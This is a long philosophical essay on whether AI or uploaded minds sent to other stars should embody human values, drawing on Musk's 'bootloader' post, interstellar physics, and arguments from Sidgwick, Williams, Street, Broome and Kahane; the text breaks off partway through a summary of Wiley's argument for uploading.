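# Human Goodness and the Universe: Should the Minds We Send to Other Stars Have Human Values?

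## The claim, the question and what sending minds to other stars would involve

Humans may one day send minds to other stars. Whether those minds should have human values is a question in ethics, and partly in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Some people hold that human goodness makes the universe better. By human goodness they mean the part of human character and conduct worth keeping, such as kindness, fairness and love, which excludes much that humans merely happen to want. If human goodness does improve the universe, settling other star systems with descendants who lack human values looks like a loss, however well those descendants fare. Others answer that humanity makes the universe neither better nor worse, or that good successors need not resemble us.

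The dispute reached a wide public on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, wrote in a post on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In the metaphor, humanity is the bootloader and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is the operating system.

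The post had drawn 5.6 million views when Émile Torres, a philosopher and declared critic of plans for digital successors, gathered responses to it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally torn off a mask. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, asked other users whether they believed humanity had been a bootloader for a successor species all along. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) classed the post as successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. The magazine also noted that an aspiration to become a galactic civilisation appears on the website of Terafab, a chip factory Musk's companies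 are planning in Texas, and asked who the "we" in that aspiration was.

The question is fair because the post leaves open whether any humans would travel and what the superintelligence would care about. Musk's other statements suggest different answers. In an August 2014 tweet, which Ginevra Davis quotes at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not just a biological boot loader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats the new post as recasting an old warning as a possible success. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded in February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Yet in July, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), Musk told The Economist that his real mission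 had always been to preserve human consciousness and carry it into the far future, and that AI was now a necessary part of the plan.

Musk went further in that direction on 1 December, in an interview with Tablet magazine that Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese. He denied that humans should leave the stage and said they should remain as a safety backstop for digital intelligence. He retold his quarrel with Larry Page, a founder of Google, who had called him a "speciesist" for wanting to make sure the future included humans as well as machine consciousness. He also listed values he would like AI to have: freedom of action and of thought, self-expression, and reward by merit. His reason, which Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes in English, was that these values "are not worldwide" and that he likes them.

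### Two claims that can come apart

People might want to pass on a value because they like it or because they think the universe is better for having it, and people arguing about Musk's post tend to confuse these two reasons. The debate involves two claims. The value claim is that human goodness adds value to the universe. The design claim is that any sentient beings humans send out should therefore embody human values. A being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Human values are what humans care about for its own sake, either as they are now or as they would be after reflection.

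Someone can accept the value claim and reject the design claim. She might think that kindness improves the universe wherever it exists, and that a kind creature without human tastes would improve it just as much. Or she might worry about what other human values the minds would have, since many humans value rank, revenge and defeating outsiders for their own sake.

A person can also coherently hold the reverse combination. Someone who thinks that humanity makes no difference to how good the universe is may still want human values on the ship, much as parents want their grandchildren to speak the family language, or may trust minds like their own not to come back as enemies. Musk's December remarks are closest to this position, judging by his stated reason, and Page's charge of speciesism was aimed at this sort of preference. The charge does not apply to the value claim, because a person could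 drop every preference for humans as such and still believe that love and fairness make the universe better.

The "therefore" in the design claim also needs its own defence. If human goodness adds value, a ship without it lacks one good thing. The design claim also requires that nothing else aboard would make up for the lack, and that travellers with human values would in practice carry the good part of human nature and not mainly the rest. People who agree about the value claim can disagree about both assumptions.

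### Why the travellers would probably be digital

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.24 light years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977 and moves at about 17 kilometres a second, would take about 75,000 years to travel that far. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years. That speed is about 150 times the spacecraft record, set by the Parker Solar Probe at its closest pass to the Sun.

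Reaching such speeds takes a lot of energy, roughly ½*mv*² for a mass *m* at speed *v*. At a tenth of light speed, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. A ship of a hundred tonnes would need 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, close to a month of the world's energy use, not counting engine losses or the energy needed to stop.

Living passengers would add a lot of mass. One person needs roughly five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, or about 77 tonnes over 42 years. Recycling would greatly reduce this, but the recycling plant, living quarters and radiation shielding also have mass, and a lasting colony needs many people. Frozen embryos would weigh almost nothing, but with no adults aboard, a machine would have to raise the children on arrival, so it would still matter what the machine cares about.

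A digital mind needs power, cooling and shielding, and its builders can switch it off for the voyage. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated that a spacecraft with about the computing power of a human brain would have a mass of dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the years 2050 to 2060. The International Space Station has a mass of about 420 tonnes and keeps around seven people alive with regular deliveries from the ground. The estimate depends on a guess about how much computing a brain does and on hardware trends that would have to hold for decades, so I would trust only its order of magnitude. Electronics tolerate deep space better than human bodies do, but radiation can still damage them, and Hein and Baxter named protecting the AI from it as a neglected problem.

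Digital travellers have another advantage, which matters more for ethics than the saving in mass. If a probe could mine asteroids and build copies of itself, a single launch would be enough for a whole galaxy. Engineers call this a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-copying machines. If every probe makes one copy of itself in each round, 37 rounds produce about 137 billion probes, more than the lower estimates of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Suppose each hop covers ten light years at a tenth of light speed, and a probe then spends 400 years building its successors. The frontier would advance ten light years every 500 years and cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in five million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

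Not everyone who works on space settlement accepts that biological humans will stay at home. Mindplex's essay *The elephant at Starbase* (2025) describes an online conference of July 2025 on whether to leave expansion to AI. The physicist Frank Tipler supported this, and Stefano Vaj wanted to widen the word "humanity" beyond biology. The other speakers, among them the Mars advocate Robert Zubrin, granted AI an important role but insisted that biological humans must keep an essential one. The essay itself favours leaving expansion to AI. It argues that space enthusiasts should learn to see the AIs as persons and as humanity's "mind children", and adds that some of our biological grandchildren might follow them as software. The physical case for digital travellers is strong, at least for the first ships. But the travellers could be persons, or our children, and still have bad values.

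### Why a launch is hard to correct

On Earth, people who build a mind with the wrong values can hope to notice and change it. Distance makes both harder. If something went wrong at Proxima Centauri, observers on Earth would learn of it 4.24 years later, and their reply would take another 4.24 years to arrive, so the problem would have about eight and a half years to grow. A message would take around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, about 18 times the 5,500 years that Musk, in the interview Huxiu translated, gives as the age of civilisation, counting from the start of Sumerian writing.

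Sending a second ship to stop the first is no better. Suppose a ship leaves at a tenth of light speed, and 50 years later its makers regret it and launch another at twice the speed. The second ship catches up 100 years after the first launch, ten light years away. The first ship could have reached Proxima Centauri 58 years before that and started building.

Radio travels faster than any ship. In the example of the self-copying probes, the frontier moves at two per cent of light speed, so a correction sent at any time would eventually overtake it. But it would work only if the minds that received it were willing to let strangers on a distant planet rewrite what they care about. The delay therefore makes the choice before launch matter far more than it would at home, though later correction remains physically possible. It also limits Musk's idea of humans as a safety backstop, which works only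 where humans are close enough to act.

### Obeying a value and embodying it

A designer could respond to all this by building probes that obey someone who holds human values. To embody those values, a probe would have to be moved by them itself. A hired carer who feeds a child because the contract requires it may do the same things all day as a father who feeds her because he loves her. They act differently when the contract doesn't cover a situation or the employer stops answering.

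Interstellar distance puts every obedient probe in that position. Even at the nearest star, a probe would wait eight and a half years for a reply from home, so it would spend most of its time acting on old instructions and its own reading of them. Putting somebody on board to give the orders would help, but the same question would then arise about the passenger's values. Musk proposes to "imbue AI with those values", as quoted by Freedom Bunker, which sounds more like having AI embody the values than obey orders. In the interview, he mentioned with approval a suggestion he had heard at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise humanity's total freedom of action. An AI could pursue that goal for its own sake without loving freedom in its own life, so a machine with "human values" in this sense can care about humans without having the sort of care that humans have for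 one another.

The distinction matters for the value claim as well as for safety. Those who hold the value claim usually mean that human goodness has final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake. A painkiller is good because of the relief it brings, while most people would say the relief is good in itself. Kindness is useful on a crowded ship, but those who hold the claim would count the absence of human goodness as a loss even among minds so self-sufficient that none of them ever needed kindness from another. If the caring itself has final value, a fleet of machines that only follow kind orders may contain none of that value.

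### The four ships

Imagining four ships helps to separate these questions. All four would head for lifeless star systems, carry equally capable crews and last equally long, but their builders can send only one.

The first ship carries uploads with human values. An upload is a digital mind made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one yet, and philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original, but the example only requires that the copy still cares about what the original cared about. These travellers miss their friends, tell jokes, argue about fairness and reconcile. Like all human-derived minds, including biological descendants and AIs, they exist because humans brought them about. They differ from the others in how much of a human being they retain.

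The second ship carries kind strangers. They are sentient, and they care about the welfare of everyone who can be harmed or helped, including humans. But their tastes are alien. They hear music as noise, form no couples or families, and may spend a century absorbed in a pattern in magnetic fields that no human could find interesting.

The third ship carries contented minds that care about nobody. Each enjoys a single pleasure over and over, and the pleasure is real. None is cruel or in pain. If the mind in the next processor stopped, the others would not notice or care.

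The fourth ship carries machines that have no conscious experience but mine, build and spread as well as any of the others. The design claim covers only sentient beings, so this ship serves as a comparison.

Anyone who would send the uploads ahead of the kind strangers must either think that something in the human form of life matters besides kindness, or be favouring their own. A preference for the kind strangers over the contented minds is harder to interpret, because the contented minds lack both care for one another and variety. A person who rejects the third ship may be objecting to the selfishness or only to the monotony, and asking them about a crew of selfish minds with a thousand pleasures would help show which. Comparing the contented minds with the unfeeling machines tests whether sentience matters on its own. Someone who ranks those two ships equally gives pleasure no weight when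 it comes without care, while someone who thinks that only felt pleasure matters might rank the third ship level with the first, or above it.

The builders might not know which of these last two ships they had launched, because there is no accepted test for whether a digital mind feels anything, and a machine on either ship could report great contentment. In his post, Musk mentions only intelligence, which all four crews have.

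## What it means to say the universe is neutral about humanity

A builder ranking the four ships will eventually hear that the universe does not care which one leaves. People often express this by saying the universe is neutral about humanity, but they use "neutral" for at least four different claims, which have different consequences for the ships.

The least controversial claim is that the universe has no attitudes, so it doesn't approve of human kindness and wouldn't miss it. Some religious believers disagree, but most other people accept this. The claim has no bearing on the ranking, because a builder who prefers the kind strangers and a builder who prefers the contented minds can both accept it.

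Other people mean that all value is mind-dependent, so it exists only because some being cares, or would care on reflection. The ranking then depends on whose caring counts. Most human builders would think the contented minds a poor choice, but those minds are doing perfectly by their own standards, since each wants its one pleasure and has it. The unfeeling machines are a harder case because they pursue goals without feeling anything. If that is not a way of caring, nothing on their ship matters to anyone on it.

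A person who calls the universe neutral can also believe that some things really are good, and mean only that their goodness doesn't depend on species. Pleasure or kindness then counts equally whoever has it. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argues in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* for an ethic that puts the universe and its life first, and not just humans. Under this kind of impartiality, the uploads get no credit simply for being human. The rest of the ranking remains open, because an impartial judge can still think that love is better than its absence.

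In population ethics, the study of how to value different possible populations, neutrality is instead the view that adding new happy beings makes the world neither better nor worse. If that view is right, the crews' own happiness doesn't make any launch better than not launching. The uploads may be an exception, because if copying a brain carries the person over into the copy, their ship prolongs existing lives rather than adding new ones.

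### From "the universe does not care" to "nothing would be lost"

People who say that the universe does not care often go on to say that nothing would be lost if human goodness disappeared. Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The universe is neutral about whether human goodness continues.
2. If the universe is neutral about whether something continues, its continuing has no value.
3. If a thing's continuing has no value, nothing is lost when it ends.
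4. So nothing would be lost if human goodness ended.

Premise 3 is close to a definition. The trouble lies in the first two premises, which have to use "neutral" in the same sense.

If "neutral" means that the universe has no attitudes, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false. Premise 2 would be true only if value consisted in the universe's approval, which hardly anyone on either side believes. It would also imply that treating a child's toothache is pointless, since the universe has no attitude toward that either, and nobody accepts that conclusion.

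Premise 2 also fails if "neutral" means that value depends on valuers. Money has value only because people accept it, but losing your savings is still a loss. The premise also fails if "neutral" means impartial between species. A judge at a music competition can be impartial between the players and still hear that some play better than others.

The inference is strongest if "neutral" means that new happy lives add no value. This would remove one main reason for regretting an empty future. But Premise 2 would still depend on assuming that kindness and love have no value beyond the happiness of the new beings who have them, and that nobody now alive has a stake in whether kindness and love survive. Premise 1 is also much more doubtful in this sense than when it meant only that galaxies have no feelings.

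### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

The best-known statement of impartiality comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who defended utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) starts from a single life. A prudent person gives next year's good as much weight as today's, apart from differences in certainty, and so forms an idea of her good on the whole. Sidgwick builds the idea of universal good in the same way, by adding up the goods of all sentient beings. It seems self-evident to him that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. He adds that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally and not just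 at a part of it. From these two principles he derives a duty to give anyone else's good as much weight as one's own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or achieve.

The words in brackets show that Sidgwick was using a figure of speech. He was describing how things look to someone who has stopped favouring her own position, and he did not need the universe to have a view. Elsewhere in the book he warned against basing ethics on God's will or on what accords with nature, because this can lead people to confuse what is with what ought to be. His warning applies equally to people who infer from cosmic indifference that nothing is worth saving and to people who take the word "bootloader" to show that humans have a cosmic job to finish.

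Sidgwick favored no species over another, but he did favor conscious beings over unconscious ones. He saw nothing good or bad in the movements of particles in a living body, considered apart from any experience. He admitted that cultivated people value knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sake, but he thought that on calm reflection they could justify this only by what such things contribute to the happiness of sentient beings. A follower of Sidgwick would therefore see no value in the unfeeling machines themselves, and would send the contented minds rather than the uploads if the contented minds had more pleasure. Sidgwick observed that people who never care about others miss the pleasures of affection, but engineers might build minds for which this is not true.

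Sidgwick concedes that no argument will move an egoist who says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end. But if the egoist adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to grant that anyone else's equal happiness is just as good. The same distinction applies to people who want human values on the ship. When Musk says that he likes certain values, impartiality gives no grounds for correcting him, but someone who says that human kindness makes the universe better must give the same weight to equal kindness in strangers.

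### Williams and the benevolent conquerors

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), denies that there is any cosmic point of view. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity, and Luther, who thought humans wretchedly fallen, all assumed that human beings have a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Williams argues that modern people who feel crushed by the size of the universe, such as Bertrand Russell, have kept that assumption and merely set the measure close to zero. In his view, they confuse failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. If there is no test, human activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view, unless we one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect.

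Williams defends the special status of human beings in ordinary ethics. When people hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, they organise a rescue without asking anything more about them. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, regards such favouritism as speciesism, a prejudice like racism, and would consider each individual's actual characteristics, such as self-awareness. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves gave further reasons, such as falsehoods about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason on its own. He then asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. If it is relevant because we value it, we value human beings too. If it is relevant because the world is simply better for containing self-aware beings, the critic has gone back to believing in absolute importance, as though the universe itself favoured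 self-awareness.

Williams is just as critical of the imaginary impartial observer whom many utilitarians use as a model, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He writes that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that a person who let it guide her would annihilate the planet if she could. He thinks people should extend their sympathies, including to animals, but as part of a humane outlook and not because a viewpoint outside humanity requires it. His argument is weaker than it looks because he considers only an observer who takes on suffering, and one who also took on the world's joys might spare the planet. And even if nobody could bear to feel all the pain there is, distant pain could still be as bad as pain nearby.

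Williams ends the essay by imagining the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destabilising, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters calling on everyone to stand up for human beings. He holds that this appeal to species loyalty is a real ethical one, and that people already rely on it whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They seldom have to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

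In Williams's harder version of the case, the aliens, still fair-minded and far-sighted, might conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who has renounced every human prejudice might be reluctant to agree, but could not be sure that the reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

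Williams intends this as a warning about where impartiality can lead, but at least one writer has taken the idea seriously. In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Seth Baum (2016) holds that only subjective experience has intrinsic value and that the species one is born into is an arbitrary coincidence. He allows that the consequences might be better if humanity deferred to a more advanced extraterrestrial civilisation, or even committed some form of civilisational suicide to make room for it. Baum thinks a consistent person has to face this difficult question, while Williams thinks anyone who reaches it has made a mistake much earlier in their reasoning.

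Unlike the resisters in the conquest story, who are defending people who already exist, the builders are deciding whom to create, and all four ships go to lifeless systems. Species loyalty might still favour the uploads, but that depends on who counts as one of us. In his abstract for the talk, preserved in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams recommends that we argue "from what we care about" and consider who might belong with "us". An upload who misses her friends has a strong claim to belong. The kind strangers share our concern for others and very little else, and Williams's argument doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

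In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), Williams made a related objection to Sidgwick. He argued that the impartial standpoint requires people to separate the justification of their attachments from the dispositions that make them who they are. Sidgwick could approve of a father's love for his daughter because he thought people do most good by looking after those close to them. But the father does not love her for that reason, and would be a worse father if he did. When building minds to send to other stars, even someone who accepts Sidgwick's theory may therefore want them to love each other without consulting it.

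### Whether value depends on minds

Williams assumes that nothing could be simply better unless the universe took sides. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, deny this. A realist can say that agony is bad in much the way that seventeen is prime, even if nothing in the cosmos has an opinion about it. A realist can also say that all value lies in conscious life. Sidgwick, for example, thought that only experiences were good in themselves, but he did not think they were good because somebody approved of them.

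The opposing view is that all value is mind-dependent. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, meaning our desires, approvals and judgements about what is worth doing, including those we would have after reflection. Antirealists deny this, but they can still say that people get things wrong. On one antirealist view, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so after bringing all her judgements into balance with one another, even if she hasn't noticed this yet. So a thoughtless man who sees nothing wrong with cruelty could be mistaken by his own standards. If his cruelty would survive any amount of reflection, the antirealist can condemn it by her own standards but cannot say that he has missed a fact.

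Street's argument against realism begins with evolution. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured tendencies to care about survival, help one's family, return favours, admire altruism and shun those who do deliberate harm. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simpler inclinations towards certain behaviour, which chimpanzees seem to share, rather than the judgements themselves. Language and reflection came later. She points out that many cultures accept these values and few accept their opposites, and she presents her account as well-founded speculation.

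Street then asks how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value that realists believe in. If there is no relation, she argues, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, since evolution could have led us to the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, like a boat reaching Bermuda steered only by wind and tides. Realists could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street rejects this on scientific grounds. Biologists can explain why parents care for their children by pointing out that such parents had more surviving descendants, and claiming that the parents had also detected a moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Antirealists avoid the problem because they hold that truths about value depend on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that attitudes shaped by evolution bear some relation to those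 truths.

Street's argument matters here because kindness, fairness and love are the sort of attitudes she thinks evolution encouraged. If she is right, people who say that human goodness makes the universe better cannot mean that humans discovered an independent fact about it. Sidgwick had noticed the general worry a century earlier and replied that nobody had shown that the causes of his basic axioms tended to make them false. Street's objection doesn't depend on such a tendency, because she thinks the causes had nothing to do with truth.

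In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011) defends realists against Street's argument by considering whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. Evolution made us enjoy many of the things that helped our ancestors, and it made us judge those things good. If pleasure is usually good, many of those judgements are right, even though evolution was not tracking value. If the claim about pleasure and pain is false, we are badly wrong about value, and realists should accept the sceptical conclusion. Either way, Skarsaune argues, Street has added nothing to the worries realists already had.

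An opponent can object that Skarsaune relies on a judgement about value when the reliability of such judgements is in question. Even if his reply works, it protects some values better than others. It rests on the goodness of pleasure, which the contented minds have in abundance, so a realist who believes that love is good beyond the pleasure it brings would need a further argument. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common realist answer. If evolution undermines independent reasons for action, it should also undermine independent reasons for belief, and it is very hard to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

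We can say that one future would be better than another without settling whether realism about value is true. A realist means that the better future contains more of what is in fact good, while an antirealist means that it does better by the standards of beings who care about it. People can care about events they will never see, as they do when they make a will. Mark Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, argues that the value of the philosopher Derek Parfit's life did not depend on whether Parfit's realist theory was correct. Parfit himself believed that nothing would matter without irreducible truths about value. Similarly, a crew's kindness to one another would not become worthless to us just because we had changed our minds about metaethics.

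Antirealists must choose whose standards to judge the future by, a choice realists can avoid. If they use the standards of whoever lives in the future, then any future whose inhabitants approve of it counts as a success, and the builders could guarantee success by designing crews that are easy to please. If they use the standards of people now, designing such crews would not guarantee success, and a galaxy of minds that care about nobody may be a bad outcome even if those minds are satisfied. The second option seems closer to how people deliberate, since a person who refuses a pill that would make her happy to abandon her children is judging by the values she has before taking it. Realists can add that moral truth would guide any sufficiently advanced mind, but that claim does not follow from realism.

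### If nothing matters

It is also possible that realists are right about what value would have to be, but that nothing of the kind exists. Guy Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* (2016) sets out the argument that nothing matters, because nothing matters objectively and to matter just is to matter objectively. Kahane notes that philosophers have given strong, independent arguments for each premise, though few accept both.

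He contrasts this with a story that the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare told about a young Swiss guest who had read Camus and despaired that nothing mattered. Hare got him to agree that to say something matters is to express concern, and then asked, "Whose concern?" The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and his despair passed. Hare's argument works only if he was right about what "matters" means, which Parfit and other realists deny.

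Thomas Nagel (1971) answers the common claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years, and his answer applies whatever "neutral" means. He argues in *The Absurd* that if the claim is true, then nothing about that distant time matters now, including the fact that our actions will not matter then. He adds that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one might be infinitely absurd, and that people as large as the universe would have the same problem. Filling the galaxy with our descendants would therefore not make our lives less absurd. Nagel thinks our lives seem absurd because we take them seriously but can always step back and see that our reasons rest on nothing further. He concludes that if nothing matters from the standpoint of eternity, then that does not matter either, and he recommends irony over Camus's heroic defiance.

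Kahane agrees with the main point but objects to the ending, because if nothing matters, there is no reason to be ironic either. Nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, cannot justify despair, relief or carrying on as before. He thinks we should fear believing in nihilism, because people who sincerely believed it would probably stop caring about many things. In the case of the ships, a nihilist has no grounds for mourning human goodness or for replacing it, so it is contradictory to argue that we should hand the stars to machines because nothing matters.

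### Whether new happy lives make the world better

Many people think that creating happy people does not in itself improve the world, though few believe that nothing matters. Most would not criticise a childless couple on the ground that a child of theirs would have had a good life. In the best-known statement of this view, the philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. For him, happiness matters because it is good for someone, and a person who never exists misses nothing. He accepted that if humanity died out because everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad need have happened.

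This intuition of neutrality covers a fairly wide range of lives that go well enough, including those of all the sentient crews among the four ships. It seldom extends to misery, since nearly everyone agrees that launching a ship full of beings in agony would make things worse.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist who felt the pull of the intuition himself, showed how hard it is to make it consistent. Consider one living person and one possible new person, with numbers for how well their lives go:

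| World | Living person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| D | 75 | 70 |

If "neutral" means that adding the new person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then B and C are both as good as A, and so as good as each other. But C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both, and in C one is better off and the other is no worse off. Neutrality in this sense can therefore hold for at most one level of wellbeing, whereas the intuition covered a whole range.

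A defender can instead say that A and B are not comparable, meaning that B is neither better than A, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Broome's answer uses D, which most people would rank above B, since the living person loses 5 and the new person gains 20. If D were worse than A, then B, which is worse than D, would also be worse than A. That contradicts the claim that adding the new person is neutral, so D is not worse than A. Yet D differs from A only in that a living person has been harmed and a supposedly neutral life has been added, so the neutral addition has cancelled the harm. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy, because adding something neutral should leave the harm as bad as it was.

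If taxpayers made real sacrifices to launch a ship with a happy crew, someone who holds the intuition would expect to say that this made the world worse, since the sacrifices are bad and the crew adds nothing. Broome's argument shows that they may not be able to say so. It also shows that they cannot be indifferent to how the crew's lives go. If the builders can give the same minds better lives, they should, even if they had no duty to create those minds. A defender can still hold that people have no obligation to create happy beings, because Broome is objecting to a claim about how good the world is, not a claim about duty.

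### To whom a lost future is a loss

If a ship never leaves, the minds it would have carried cannot complain. If human goodness disappeared, the losers might include people alive now, who want others to finish their projects and care whether love and music continue. Some people would add the dead, whose memory and work would perish. A loss might also make the world worse without making any particular person worse off. People find the intuition of neutrality attractive largely because it lets them avoid counting losses of this last kind.

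Émile Torres, who gathered the responses to Musk's post, proposed a classification in 2025 that depends on the same issue. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People who hold equivalence views think extinction can be bad only because of the process, so they would see nothing bad in humanity dying out because everyone freely chose to have no children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and adds that a violent extinction would be unimaginably bad.

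People who hold further-loss views think that being extinct would be bad as well. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends everything that might have come later. Writers in this group disagree about what would be lost. Many name future wellbeing, others name art, science and friendship, and some name the only moral agents in the universe, which raises the separate question of whether rarity adds importance. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing, usually because of the suffering in human life or the damage humans do to other species. Most still oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction.

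Suppose that humans on Earth died out peacefully after the launch. People who hold an equivalence view would not object to the extinction, whichever ship had left. People who hold a further-loss view could regard the contented minds as a full replacement if they mourn only the loss of wellbeing, but not if they mourn the loss of friendship or moral choice. A pro-extinctionist concerned about suffering might be glad if the crew was either contented or unable to feel, and would worry most about the uploads, who can grieve.

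The word "extinction" can hide these disagreements, because two people can agree that humanity must survive and still want to send different minds to other stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include the unfeeling machines. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, whatever they are made of. Their definition includes the uploads and very probably the kind strangers, but it excludes the machines if moral status requires feeling.

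## Whether being rare makes humanity more important

Some people would regret human extinction because humans may be the only moral agents in the universe. They think losing the only such species would be worse than losing one of millions. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) developed this idea in reply to the common feeling that nothing human can matter in a universe of about 300 sextillion stars.

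Kahane argues that the size of the universe cannot reduce anyone's value. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and it feels the same in a small universe as in an infinite one. Significance, however, can change with the surroundings. Something is significant, in his sense, if it has or produces enough value to make a real difference, so that it deserves attention. A stain on your suit is a small misfortune. It is just as bad after you witness a terrible accident, but it no longer deserves any thought.

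Cosmic significance is the attention a thing deserves when we take everything in the universe into account. Williams called this idea an illusion because the universe has no point of view. Kahane answers that it doesn't need one. We can compare the value of things across the universe just as we compare it across a country, even if all value comes from human attitudes. His argument is then short:

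1. Human beings have value.
2. If there is no life beyond Earth, hardly anything else in the universe has value.
3. So if we are alone, we have most of the value in the universe and are immensely significant.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, since they agree that the agony and death of innocent people matter. The second is more open to dispute. Some people think that canyons and mountains have value even if nobody ever sees them, and the universe probably has trillions of canyons, whose total value might far exceed ours. Kahane finds this absurd. He thinks that if God had to choose between a barren universe full of splendid canyons and a dull-looking one with sentient life, God should clearly create the one with sentient life. But other animals are sentient too, so to show that humans in particular are significant, Kahane needs the further claim that thought, love or moral choice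 gives humans special value, which most people grant.

He accepts that if the universe has many other civilisations, we are far less significant and our extinction would matter less. Nobody yet knows whether there are many others.

### From value to significance

Suppose humanity's value is 100 units. That is all the value in the universe if we are alone, and a millionth of it if we are one of a million similar civilisations. But if humanity disappears, the universe loses 100 units in either case, so a person who simply adds up value has as much reason to prevent the loss whether or not we are alone.

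Shares matter when people have to divide their help. A doctor with a thousand patients can give each of them less time than a doctor with one, though each patient's pain is just as bad. Humans deciding whether to preserve their own civilisation are not dividing their help with aliens they will never meet. So if humanity is significant as well as valuable, it ranks higher, but its extinction is not any worse for that reason alone.

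Kahane also gives a reason why it might be worse. He thinks that intelligence is more valuable if it is rare, just as the remains of an ancient statue are more valuable if no others like it exist. This is plausible for things people value partly because they are unique, such as a language or a style of music. It is less plausible for experiences. A toothache is no worse if it is the only one in the galaxy, and it is hard to see why a pleasant afternoon should be better. The idea also has the odd implication that founding new civilisations in space makes each civilisation less valuable, because civilisations become less rare.

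Even if rarity does add value, humanity itself may not have to survive. Kahane says it is good if beings like us exist, but not especially important that they be humans "or anything especially like us". In his view, we matter because we happen to be here and nobody could easily replace us. He adds that being the most significant thing in an empty universe is no great achievement, since even a snail's faint feelings would be precious there. On this view, the contented minds would be precious too, and the kind strangers could replace humanity without much loss.

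### Wiley's argument for sending digital minds

Keith Wiley (2018), in *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, goes from rarity to a duty to settle other stars. Wiley, who is affiliated with two organisations that promote brain preservation and uploading, wanted a better reason for uploading than the wish to live longer. He sets out fifteen numbered steps, which reduce to these:

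1. Only consciousness can give the universe a purpose.
2. Most intelligent species develop uploading and AI before they can travel between stars.
3. Digital minds can travel between stars far more easily than biological ones.
4. So if intelligent species were common, digital settlers would have reached us by now. They have not, so intelligent species are extremely rare.
5. So humanity is responsible for nearly all the purpose in our galaxy.
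6. A species that stays in one solar system runs an unacceptable risk of extinction.
7. So humanity must settle other stars, and must develop digital minds to do it.

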